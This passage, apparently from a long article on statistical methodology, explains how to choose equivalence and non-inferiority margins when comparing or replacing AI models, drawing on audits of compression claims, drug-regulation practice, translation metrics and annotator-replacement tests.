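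Singh calculates that this pair would need 2,730 problems to show equivalence within 2 points. The correct z-value for 80% power raises this to about 3,780. Singh chose the example because it is easy to follow, and notes that it is the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Both models in the pair are compressed, so the 2,730 figure does not apply directly to claims that a compressed model matches its original.

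Singh collected 1,707 pairs of published results, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task, for models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median disagreement rate was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. Calculating the ratio separately for each pair gives a lower median of 3.85, which excludes 145 pairs with no net change. In 128 of those 145, the compressed model still got a different set of questions right.

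The factor of five depends on test size as well as compression. Most of the 1,707 comparisons come from MMLU, which Singh split by subject, and many use few questions. If compression had no true effect on accuracy and the disagreement rate were 12%, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 1.9 points on 150 questions and 0.2 points on 10,000. The net change shrinks as the test grows but the disagreement rate does not, so larger tests would give a larger ratio. The results come from community uploads to one leaderboard and from a single vendor, so they describe published evaluations rather than compression in general.

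### An audit of 17 claims

Singh also audited developers' claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original or negligibly different. The audit covered papers that introduce compression methods, official model pages and blogs, and documentation from companies that make software for running models. Singh included every one of these sources that made such a claim using a phrase from a list fixed in advance. This produced 17 claims, with 7 from papers, 7 from model pages and blogs, and 3 from vendor documentation. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, and Singh resolved their disagreements.

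One claim dropped out because the recorded quotation turned out not to appear in its source. For the other 16, Singh found:

- None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was a measured result.
- None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim, though three did so for other tasks.
- Five reported too little, or used the wrong kind of score, for Singh to check whether the test was large enough.

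Singh checked the remaining 11 against a margin of 2 points. None of the sources reported a disagreement rate, so Singh took the rates from the 1,707 comparisons. Ten had used enough questions. The original GPTQ paper used 1,838 and needed 2,010, but Singh treats it as undecided because a lower but plausible disagreement rate would reverse the result. With the corrected z-value, the other ten still have enough questions, but the GPTQ paper needs about 2,780. Even at the lower quartile of disagreement rates, it would need 1,889, slightly more than it used.

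The audit found missing margins much more often than small tests. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false, and warns that 16 sources are not a representative sample. The ten that pass each used 12,410 to 42,701 questions, usually pooled from several benchmarks, so they may still have too few on any one benchmark to show equivalence there.

### How much change is normal

Some answers change between runs even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard math and programming problems, with the usual randomness in its choice of words. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 problems. A version compressed to 4 bits matched the first run on 35. Someone who saw only the compressed model's five changed outcomes might blame compression, but nine outcomes changed between the unmodified model's two runs.

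A company that wants to limit such changes needs a separate margin for them, such as a cap on the share of questions that go from right to wrong. It should also measure how often the current model changes its own answers, using far more than 40 problems. The scoring method has to stay the same too. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's reported math accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

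### Groups that gain and groups that lose

Changes can also cancel in an average when they go in opposite directions for different groups of questions or users. The small gap between Knopov and Shvai's two training methods is an average over five image sets. The new method was 0.028 AUROC better on one set and 0.012 worse on another, and both gaps are larger than the margin. With two runs per method, these gaps are uncertain.

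Accuracy on a small group of questions can fall sharply with little effect on the overall average. If a group accounts for 10% of the questions and accuracy on the rest stays the same, the group's accuracy can fall by almost 50 points before the average falls by 5.

Kaplan's ratings show how uneven a loss can be. The table gives the average change on the 7-point scale after one method compressed two models to 3 bits per weight.

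| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic word problems | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| English prose | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Short Python functions | −0.84 | −3.11 |
| Chinese prose | −0.91 | −2.02 |
| Hard math and programming | −1.11 | −1.86 |
| All 220 prompts | −0.70 | −1.84 |

Neither model comes close to passing overall with Kaplan's margin of 0.3. But the overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of a company's traffic were arithmetic and 20% hard problems, the compressed Qwen model's average loss would be 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1.11, or 0.29 points. That is just inside the margin, although one request in five would get a much worse answer.

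The solution is to set a margin for each group that matters, but testing groups separately brings two difficulties. One is that small groups often give inconclusive results. When Kaplan compared two samples from the unmodified Qwen model, they passed as equivalent over all 220 prompts. Within the five prompt types, which had 40 to 60 prompts each, they passed only on arithmetic. Since two samples from the same model failed on the other four types, a failure in a group of that size is weak evidence of harm.

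Running many tests also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a company tests 20 groups and the new model is worse by exactly the margin in all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company that wants to announce which groups are safe has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction is to run each test at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which nearly doubles the data needed for each group.

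Knopov and Shvai point out that a single claim that all the groups are equivalent needs no correction, because every test has to pass, as with the two one-sided tests in TOST. This requirement lowers power. If each of 20 independent tests has 80% power, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 99% power in each group, and roughly twice as much data. Testing the same comparison at two margins, such as 1 point and 2 points, needs no correction either, because any result that passes at 1 point also passes at 2.

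### Drift over successive replacements

A margin limits the loss from one replacement, but companies replace their models repeatedly. If each version scores ten percent below the last, five replacements leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the original score. Accuracy that started at 80% would fall to 47%.

That exact sequence is unlikely if the company tests every version, because a model that is truly ten percent worse passes at most 5% of the time. Versions with smaller losses are much more likely to pass. If each version loses five percent of the previous version's accuracy and the tests are large, nearly all will pass, and after five replacements accuracy will fall from 80% to 62%.

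In drug trials, bio-creep occurs when a slightly inferior drug passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard treatment, and then serves as the comparison for the next drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea, which they trace to a 2008 paper by Fleming, to medical software that manufacturers keep updating. They describe two simple approval rules, one that compares each update with the version now in use and one that compares it with the version regulators first approved. Neither rule limits the number of mistakes over a long series of updates, and in their simulations, policies without such a limit regularly let performance deteriorate.

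Comparing every update with the original is still the more direct protection against drift, because any update that correctly passes has a total loss of less than one margin. It also needs much less data than using a smaller margin at each step. Each step would need a margin of about 2.1% to keep the total loss over five replacements below ten percent. That is a fifth of the original margin on the log scale, so each test would need 25 times as much data.

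A fixed reference does not protect improvements, though. If the model's score has risen from 80% to 90% since the original version, an update that lowers it to 78% can still pass with a 5-point margin. The company can prevent this by also comparing each update with the best version so far.

Feng and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, in which an update must be better on at least one measure and within the margin on all the others. This standard alone does not stop performance from drifting down over successive updates. One program they mention looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It caught 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. Suppose the margin is 5 points. An update that moves these rates to 88% and 84% qualifies, and so does a second update that then moves them to 83% and 85%. Each update improves one measure, but together they leave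 the program 4 points worse on both.

Repeated testing is a problem even with a fixed reference, since every inadequate update has up to a 5% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit this risk over the whole series of updates. The policies test only on newly collected data and use a method called alpha-investing, which gives the manufacturer a limited allowance for error. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each approval adds to it. In simulations, the policies controlled deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates that simpler rules would have approved.

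Those simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees can fail when the population changes over time. The original model's old score also becomes a poor reference, because the model might do better or worse on today's cases. For a fair comparison, the company has to keep the original model and test it on the same current cases as each update.

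## Margins derived from the consequences of a difference

The most direct way to choose ε is to work out how large a difference would have to be before someone should act differently. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People compare two systems in order to make a decision, such as whether to replace one with the other.
2. The costs and benefits of each option depend on the true difference between the systems.
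3. At some difference the better option changes. If the new system is worse by less than this, the company should switch, and if it is worse by more, the company should keep the current one.
4. A wrong test result does harm only when it leads to the wrong decision.

If all four hold, ε should be the difference at which replacing the system stops being better than keeping it. A larger margin could allow a replacement whose losses exceed its savings, and a smaller one could rule out a worthwhile replacement.

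### A break-even calculation

Suppose a cheaper model saves $0.002 per query. Switching pays as long as the extra errors cost less than that, so the largest tolerable rise in the error rate is

ε = saving per query / cost of one error

The table applies this to three error costs. The last column gives the number of questions each model must answer for 80% power, assuming both models are 80% accurate and are tested on separate sets of questions. It also assumes a non-inferiority test, since the company would not reject a model for making fewer errors.

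| Cost of one error | Tolerable rise in errors | Questions per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.02 | 10 points | 198 |
| $0.10 | 2 points | about 4,950 |
| $20 | 0.01 points | about 198 million |

The saving is the same in every row, so the right margin depends on what an error costs. It is ten points for a product where an error costs two cents, and a thousandth of that, 0.01 points, where an error costs $20.

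No company will run 198 million test questions. A company could instead keep its current model, or have a person check the answers so that fewer errors end up costing $20. It should not choose a margin just because it can run enough questions to test it. In its 2025 draft guideline, EMA calls it bad practice to define an "arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial can exclude a relevant loss, and tells drug makers to acknowledge that they cannot show what they set out to show.

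A real calculation has more terms, such as the cost of switching. If switching costs $10,000 and the company expects to serve 10 million queries before it switches again, that adds $0.001 per query, which halves the saving and every margin in the table. The cost of an error is usually uncertain. If it is between $0.05 and $0.20, the break-even point (ignoring the switching cost) is between 4 points and 1 point, and only the 1-point margin is safe over the whole range.

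Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use prices like these to compare language models, combining the dollar values of a mistake, added delay and declining to answer into a single figure. On difficult math questions, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were more economical once a mistake cost more than $0.01. They conclude that errors in meaningful work usually cost far more than running the model. The $0.01 figure applies to the models and prices of 2025, but if the general conclusion is right, most break-even margins for serious work will be narrow.

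"Equivalent" is a poor description of a result that meets these margins. When an error costs $0.02, a model that is right 73% of the time can, given enough data, pass as equivalent to one that is right 80% of the time, even though its users would see 35% more errors. The company should report that the switch is financially worthwhile, since that is what it has shown.

The calculation also gives no reason for the company to demand 95% confidence. If the break-even point is 2 points and the true rise in errors is 2.1, switching is a mistake, but it costs only $0.0001 per query. A company that wanted only the lowest expected cost would act on its best estimate of the difference. Requiring a successful test at the break-even point favors the current model, which is sensible if the switch is hard to reverse or if a mistake would harm someone other than the company.

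### When different people bear the costs

Suppose an error costs the company $0.02 in customer support and the user $0.10 in wasted time. If the company counts only its own costs, it can tolerate a rise in errors of up to 10 percentage points in exchange for the $0.002 saving (0.002/0.02). If it also counts the user's costs, the limit falls to 1.7 points (0.002/0.12). Users who get no share of the saving have no reason to accept any rise.

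The four premises do not specify whose interests count. Drug regulators prioritize those of patients. The EMA says the margin for relative efficacy should be based on knowledge of the disease and on patients' experiences, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. By that standard, a manufacturer's lower production costs would not justify a wider margin.

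A company can at least calculate the margin with and without the users' time and publish both results. If the model passes at 10 points but not at 1.7, readers can see that the case for switching depends on leaving that time out.

### When some errors are worse than others

A margin on the error rate treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose a minor error costs $0.02 and a serious one costs $20. In every 10,000 queries, a new model makes 100 fewer minor errors and two more serious ones. Its error rate falls by about one percentage point, so it easily passes a non-inferiority test. But its errors cost $0.0038 more per query, almost twice what the company saves by switching to it.

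The company could score each answer by what its errors cost and set ε at $0.002 per query. This margin matches the decision exactly, but the test takes a lot of data because a few expensive errors account for most of the variance. If serious errors occur once in 1,000 queries, the test needs about 1.2 million queries per model. A more practical option is to set a separate margin for serious errors and test it on questions where such errors are likely.

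A system that mistranslates key words more often than another could still pass an equivalence test with a narrow margin on an automatic score. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study of machine translation for 1,600 languages, compared automatic scores with human ratings on a sample of sentences. The two usually agreed. But when a system mistranslated only the key word, people rated the sentence low because its meaning had changed completely, while the automatic scores stayed much higher than expected because almost everything else was correct.

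### When there is no single decision

A published comparison can have thousands of readers, each with a different break-even point. Someone who compresses and releases a model cannot know whether people will use it to suggest recipes or process invoices.

Koobs and Koning argue that decisions rarely depend on a single margin. They show that a pass or fail result at a fixed margin gives a decision maker all the relevant information if the loss depends only on which side of the margin the true difference lies. Practitioners find such margins hard to choose, and Koobs and Koning see this as a sign that real losses seldom take this form.

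The losses in the break-even example grow steadily with each extra error, so they don't work that way either. But the company has only two options, and which one is better changes at a single point. The company can use a test at that point to choose between them, though not to find out how much it could lose. If it struggles to name a margin, that is more likely because nobody has worked out what an error costs.

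The objection is much stronger for published research, because readers have many different break-even points. A researcher can test against the margin for one stated use, but a reader who needs a margin of 0.5 points learns very little from a pass at 2 points and needs to see the interval.

### Differences that users notice

Few teams can quantify the consequences of every error. One alternative to the full calculation is to set ε at the smallest difference that users or judges notice. Machine translation is a good field for studying this approach because researchers have collected both automatic scores and human ratings for thousands of systems.

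Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how far apart two systems' scores must be for people to notice a difference. They used 6,530 pairs of translation systems covering 94 languages. For each size of score gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps, counted how often human raters preferred the system with the better score, and fitted a curve to the results. The table shows the gap at which raters prefer the better-scoring system a given share of the time, where 50% is chance. BLEU counts word overlaps with a human translation, and ChrF counts character overlaps. COMET and CometKiwi are neural networks trained to predict quality, and CometKiwi needs no human translation for comparison.

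| Metric | 55% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 2.34 | never reached |
| ChrF | 0.33 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A one-point margin means something different on each metric. A one-point gap predicts the human preference more than 90% of the time on CometKiwi, but less than 65% of the time on BLEU.

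The meaning of a gap also depends on which systems a team compares. A 2-point BLEU gap matched human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. A BLEU margin that suits a retrained model may therefore be useless for a replacement from another supplier. Kocmi and colleagues advise against using BLEU or ChrF to compare unrelated systems.

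These figures show when people agree with a metric about which system is better, which is not quite the same as when they notice a difference. Agreement near 50% could mean that people see no difference between the systems, or that they see a clear difference that the metric fails to measure. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found evidence of such failures when people judged one system better in half of the pairs that had no statistically significant difference in BLEU. A narrow BLEU margin would not protect readers from those differences.

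Sometimes the worse system scores higher on the metric. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared machine and human translations of literature. The machine translations scored higher on every automatic metric tested. On CometKiwi, for instance, they averaged 0.760, against 0.722 for the human translations. Where readers clearly agreed with each other, they usually preferred the human translations. A publisher using a non-inferiority test on these metrics could conclude that replacing its translators had improved quality, even if readers liked the results less.

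A team can avoid relying on a metric by showing users both systems' answers, without saying which system produced which, and asking which they prefer. But people do not notice every difference that matters. Nobody using a model would detect one extra error in 10,000 answers, yet at $20 per error that difference cancels the whole saving in the break-even example. A patient may not notice a wrong dose. Users may also notice a change of tone that has no practical consequence.

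Some areas of medicine have an established minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that counts as important to patients. EMA says that the margin is a separate quantity and expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than the minimal important one. A loss can be too small to count as important but still not be negligible, so a margin equal to the smallest important difference would be too wide.

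### Preserving part of a known gain

Drug regulators often start from what the existing treatment achieves. When an effective drug exists for a serious disease, giving some patients a placebo would usually be unethical, so the trial compares the new drug with the existing one. It then has to show indirectly that the new drug works at all. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two margins for this:

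- M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials. A new drug that is worse by less than M1 still does some good.
- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. It can never be larger than M1.

FDA's review of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, illustrates the steps. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, found that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. To be cautious, FDA set M1 at the lower end of the 95% interval, 2.1 points. It then judged that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and FDA approved the drug.

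The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose a baseline model gets 60% of questions right and the current model gets 80%. M1 is 20 points, and a 10-point margin allows a replacement to lose up to half of the current model's gain over the baseline. If the baseline gets 75% right, M1 is only 5 points, and a replacement could pass with a 10-point margin while being worse than the baseline.

Allowing for sampling noise makes M1 smaller. If the scores of 60% and 80% come from 400 questions each, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 13.8 to 26.2 points. The FDA's method would set M1 at the lower end, 13.8 points, and M2 at 6.9 if the company wants to keep half of that gain. A margin of ten points would allow a loss of nearly three quarters of the gain that the data support.

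This method assumes that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If it had no effect in the new trial, showing that the two drugs perform similarly doesn't show that the new one works. A benchmark can fail in the same way. If the questions are so easy that the baseline, the current model and the replacement all score 95%, the replacement will pass even with a narrow margin, although the benchmark showed no advantage over the baseline for it to preserve.

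Researchers comparing models can check this assumption by testing the baseline again alongside the other two. The equivalent drug trial includes a placebo group. EMA considers that design the best scientifically but often hard to justify ethically, whereas rerunning an old model harms nobody. The company can then test directly whether the new model's score, N, is higher than the midpoint between the scores of the current (incumbent) model, I, and the baseline, B. This means testing whether N − (I + B)/2 is above zero. The standard error has to include the noise in all three scores.

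The answer still depends on the baseline. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, so the current model's gain over guessing is 55 points, and half of that is 27.5. A drug trial has a natural baseline in the placebo, but a company could choose guessing, the previous model or its human staff. The most relevant baseline is whatever the company would use if it had neither the current model nor the replacement.

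### Why half?

Trials of heart disease treatments usually require a drug to preserve at least half of the gain. FDA says this choice should reflect clinical judgment, but acknowledges that it also reflects practical limits. Requiring drugs to preserve more than half would often be clinically reasonable, but would usually make the trials too large to run.

EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 in its comments on FDA's draft guidance. It called the choice of fraction "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" and proposed that beating M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. FDA kept M2 in the final version. It reasoned that if denying patients the existing drug's benefit is unethical, approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would not usually be acceptable either.

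The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives the preserved fraction a narrower role in its 2025 guideline, which is still a draft. When the aim is to show that a new drug beats a placebo, preserving a fraction of the old drug's benefit guards against the possibility that the old drug works less well than it used to. If past trials put that benefit between 10 and 16 units, a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of it. But EMA does not accept a fraction as a clinical justification unless the drug maker also considers what losing the rest would mean for patients. If the old drug has a very large effect, losing half of it could be disastrous.

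The same objection applies to the models at 60% and 80%. Keeping half the gain means accepting 70% accuracy, and whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of the wrong answers. M1 is an upper limit on the loss, beyond which a replacement may be no better than the baseline, but a loss below that limit isn't necessarily acceptable.

The two regulators also disagree about advantages outside the main measurement. FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage. EMA does not let drug makers justify a wider margin with an assumed advantage. It wants them to demonstrate the advantage and then weigh it against any loss of efficacy when the results are in.

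The break-even calculation is closer to FDA's approach, since the whole margin comes from a price advantage. EMA's caution matters less for a listed price that the company already knows than for an untested claim that users will prefer the new model's style. EMA's approach also lets readers see how much accuracy the company is giving up before they hear how much money it saves, because the margin is based on accuracy alone.

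### The alternative annotator test

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data or judge other models' answers, because human annotators are slow and expensive. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified, with a margin that represents the time and money saved. The test needs at least three human annotators who have labeled some of the same items.

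The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. Let ρᶠ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρʰ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: ρᶠ ≤ ρʰ − ε (the model is worse than the annotator by at least ε)
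- Alternative hypothesis: ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε (the model is better, or worse by less than ε)

The researcher repeats this non-inferiority test for each annotator, correcting for multiple tests. If the model passes against at least half of the annotators, it can replace human annotators.

ρʰ − ρᶠ is the share of items on which the annotator does better minus the share on which the model does better, because ties cancel. If the annotator does better on 22 items out of 100, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 63, then ρʰ is 0.85, ρᶠ is 0.78 and the difference is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.061. Before the correction, the model passes at ε = 0.2 (p = 0.02) but fails at 0.15 (p = 0.10) and at 0.1 (p = 0.31).

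Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They set it highest for experts partly because experts cost more and are harder to find, so replacing them saves more. Experts are also more reliable, and a model should get less leeway when the people it has to match are unreliable. For a claim that models outperform humans, Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero, because savings are then irrelevant. A model that passes at 0.2 may therefore be worse than an expert, by an amount the researcher has decided the saving is worth.

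With simple instructions and no examples, none of six models passed under the recommended margins on two of the ten datasets. These were SummEval, in which experts rate summaries, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with language models.

### The range from 0.05 to 0.3

To see how much the margin matters, Calderon and colleagues ran the test on four models with many values of ε. Below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except a set of restaurant reviews. Above 0.3, the only failures were on SummEval and, for one model, on a set of image descriptions. They call 0.05 to 0.3 the effective range and base their practical guidelines on it.

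With a margin outside that range, the test's result is nearly certain in advance, which is a good reason not to use such a margin to tell models apart. That does not make every margin inside the range acceptable. In the same way, an exam for surgeons that everyone passes is uninformative, but making it harder until half the candidates fail does not establish how much a surgeon needs to know.

The range also depends on the models and the amount of data. Models that agreed better with annotators would pass at smaller margins, which would lower the whole range, although wrong labels would be just as harmful as before. Some failures at small margins come from having too few items. In simulations with 30 to 200 items, a model exactly as reliable as the human annotators passed at a margin of 0.2 with fewer than 50 items but did not pass at margins below 0.1.

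A justification based on consequences is stronger, and Calderon and colleagues do not rely on the range alone. They accept any ε that a researcher can reasonably justify, and list as possible grounds the cost of annotation, the annotators' expertise, the harm done by mistakes and the importance of the labels to the study. They do not convert these into a number, but applying the break-even formula in reverse shows what their recommendations imply.

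Suppose an expert label costs $2.00, a crowd worker's label costs $0.10 and a model's label costs $0.01. Replacing the expert saves $1.99 per label. With a margin of ε = 0.2, the replacement breaks even if each additional item on which the model does worse costs the study about $10. Replacing the crowd worker saves $0.09 per label, and with ε = 0.1 it breaks even at $0.90 per additional item. If a bad label costs the same in both studies, the margins should differ by a factor of 22, as the savings do, but 0.2 and 0.1 differ only by a factor of two.

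In practice the damage probably differs. Researchers tend to hire experts for work where mistakes are serious, such as judging medical images, and serious mistakes are a reason for a narrower margin. This partly offsets the effect of the larger saving, to a degree that depends on the study.

Like the error rate, the test gives every item the same weight. On one part of SummEval, the experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the original text. The model Mistral-v3 passed there because it also gave mostly top scores. Someone who wanted to find the few inconsistent summaries would need to count those items separately. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases. This changes what the difference measures, so the researcher has to justify ε again on the new scale.

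## Margins derived from measured variation

Many teams cannot say how much harm an error does or which differences their users would notice. They can instead measure variation that people already accept and use it to set the margin. Suppose any teacher at a school may mark any essay, and two teachers' marks for the same essay typically differ by 4 points. If a model's marks are within 4 points of a teacher's, the school seems to lose nothing by using it. Similarly, if a company retrains a model with a new random seed and accepts whatever change in accuracy results, it could treat a change of that size as negligible.

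### Replacing one annotator at a time

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, applied this idea to language models that label data. They tested whether a model could take one person's place in a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The procedure has four steps:

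1. Calculate α for a group of human annotators.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's and calculate α again. Do this for each person in turn.
3. Repeat both calculations on many random resamples of the items, and average the results.
4. Use TOST to compare the average α with a replacement to the average α without one.

The margin comes from two separate groups of people who labeled the same items:

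ε = (α₁ − α₂) × fraction

The researcher sets the margin as a fraction of the difference between groups, choosing a smaller fraction, such as 0.5, for a stricter test or a larger one, such as 0.8, for a looser test. If one group has an α of 0.22 and the other 0.18, a fraction of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.02. He and colleagues argue that such a margin reflects the differences researchers already tolerate between groups of people.

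He and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, people rate films from 1 to 5, and each group had 19 raters. In PolitiFact, crowd workers judge the truth of politicians' statements on a three-level scale, and each group had 43 workers. As a control, they replaced each person's labels with random ones. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each with 300 resamples.

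| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (standard deviation over repetitions) | 0.025 (0.014) | 0.034 (0.030) |
| TOST p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| TOST p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact, even though PolitiFact had the wider margin and the model changed the average α there by only 0.002. He et al. conclude that models can replace people more easily in rating films than in checking facts. That may be true, but this test is poor evidence for it, because random labels came closer to passing on PolitiFact than the model did.

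### A margin that is itself an estimate

The margin probably contributed more than the model to the failure on PolitiFact. The average α values varied by only about 0.004 between repetitions, which implies a standard error of about 0.006 for the difference. At the average margin of 0.034, the model's difference of 0.002 would pass easily, and so would the random labels' difference of 0.008. But the standard deviation of the margin was 0.030, so the margin was probably close to zero in some repetitions. With a margin of zero, even a perfect substitute fails, with a p-value of about 0.5. Three such failures in ten repetitions would be enough to raise the average p-value to 0.15.

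The margin varies so much because it depends on the gap in α between just two groups. If a researcher divides one pool of annotators at random and the groups' α values vary normally, the 90th percentile of the gap is about 13 times the 10th percentile. Two researchers with the same annotators could easily get margins of 0.004 and 0.052. It would be better to divide the annotators many times, use the typical gap, and fix the margin before testing the model. The test should also allow for the remaining uncertainty in the margin, as it should when a margin depends on an estimated standard deviation.

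He et al. show that the effect of replacing one annotator is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. The gap between two random groups usually shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of group size, so a bad substitute is more likely to pass in a large group.

The drop in α caused by random labels is a useful upper limit on the margin, much as M1 is in a drug trial. On MovieLens, random labels lowered α by 0.035, so a margin of 0.025 allows about 70% of that drop. On PolitiFact, they lowered it by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the average margin. If a substitute may lower α by at most half as much as random labels do, the margins would be 0.0175 for MovieLens and 0.004 for PolitiFact.

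### Resamples are not new data

The test also appears to treat resamples as if they were independent observations. He and colleagues divide the difference by a standard error of this form:

SE = s × √(1/B₁ + 1/B₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of α across resamples, and B₁ and B₂ are described as the sample sizes of the two sets of α scores. A researcher can make this standard error as small as desired by drawing more resamples, without collecting any new labels. The table shows the result when s is 0.05, the observed difference is 0.01 and the margin is 0.02.

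| Resamples per set | Standard error | TOST p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.0041 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |

On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples increased from 50 to 500. He and colleagues interpret this as increased stability, but the formula would produce the same trend even if the evidence were no stronger. The p-value of 0.004 therefore doesn't have its usual meaning.

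The standard deviation of the difference across resamples is an estimate of its standard error, so there is no reason to divide it by the square root of the number of resamples. The researcher can calculate the difference in each resample and check whether the middle 90% lie inside the margins. Drawing more resamples makes the ends of that interval more precise but does not narrow it. Each resample should also contain as many items as the original set. The researcher and his colleagues drew 40 items at a time from 100, which makes each α noisier than it would be with all 100.

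### Margins in standard deviations

Other researchers set the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation of individual scores, often 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

The figure of one half comes from research on health questionnaires. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, reviewed studies that estimated the smallest change that matters to patients. A typical study asks patients after treatment how much better or worse they feel, then averages the change in score among those who say "a little". The estimates clustered around half a standard deviation, with an average of 0.495.

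In *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004) recalculated the estimates and found a median of 0.42 standard deviations. The averages for individual questionnaires ran from 0.11 to 2.31, and ten of the studies may not have measured minimal changes. In one arthritis trial, the estimate ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on the questionnaire scale and on how the researchers identified patients with a minimal change. Farivar and colleagues also point out that dividing a change by the standard deviation only changes its units and gives no direct information about its importance. Even where the half-deviation rule is accurate, it gives the smallest important difference, which is too wide to serve as a margin.

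The 0.2 figure comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations small, medium and large. He offered these labels as a convention, mainly for planning sample sizes, and a small difference can still matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that variables in social science are often weakly correlated for reasons unrelated to the theory under test. Some researchers therefore disregard correlations below 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. This is a good reason not to treat a tiny effect as support for a theory, but it doesn't help a company decide how much accuracy it can lose.

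Researchers often use the stricter figure of 0.1 in observational medical studies. They consider treated and untreated patients similar in age, for example, if the group averages differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations. They use this rule to check whether a comparison is fair, not to decide how large a loss patients could accept.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on accuracy. The table converts the three rules into percentage points.

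| Accuracy | Standard deviation | 0.1 SD | 0.2 SD | 0.5 SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 points | 5 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| 80% | 40 points | 4 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 21.8 points | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 10.9 points |

At 80% accuracy, a margin of half the standard deviation between questions would let a replacement's accuracy fall to 60%. Rules that set the margin as a fraction of a standard deviation also leave open which standard deviation to use. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations could mean 8 points or 0.2 points, depending on whether the analyst uses the variation between questions or between runs.

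When the margin is a fixed multiple of the scores' standard deviation, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how noisy the scores are. For 80% power at zero true difference with separate samples, margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations require 1,713, 428 and 69 items per system. Noisier scores widen the margin by just enough to compensate. A team with careless raters therefore needs no more data than a team with careful ones, but it accepts a larger loss in performance.

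### Three points on a translation scale

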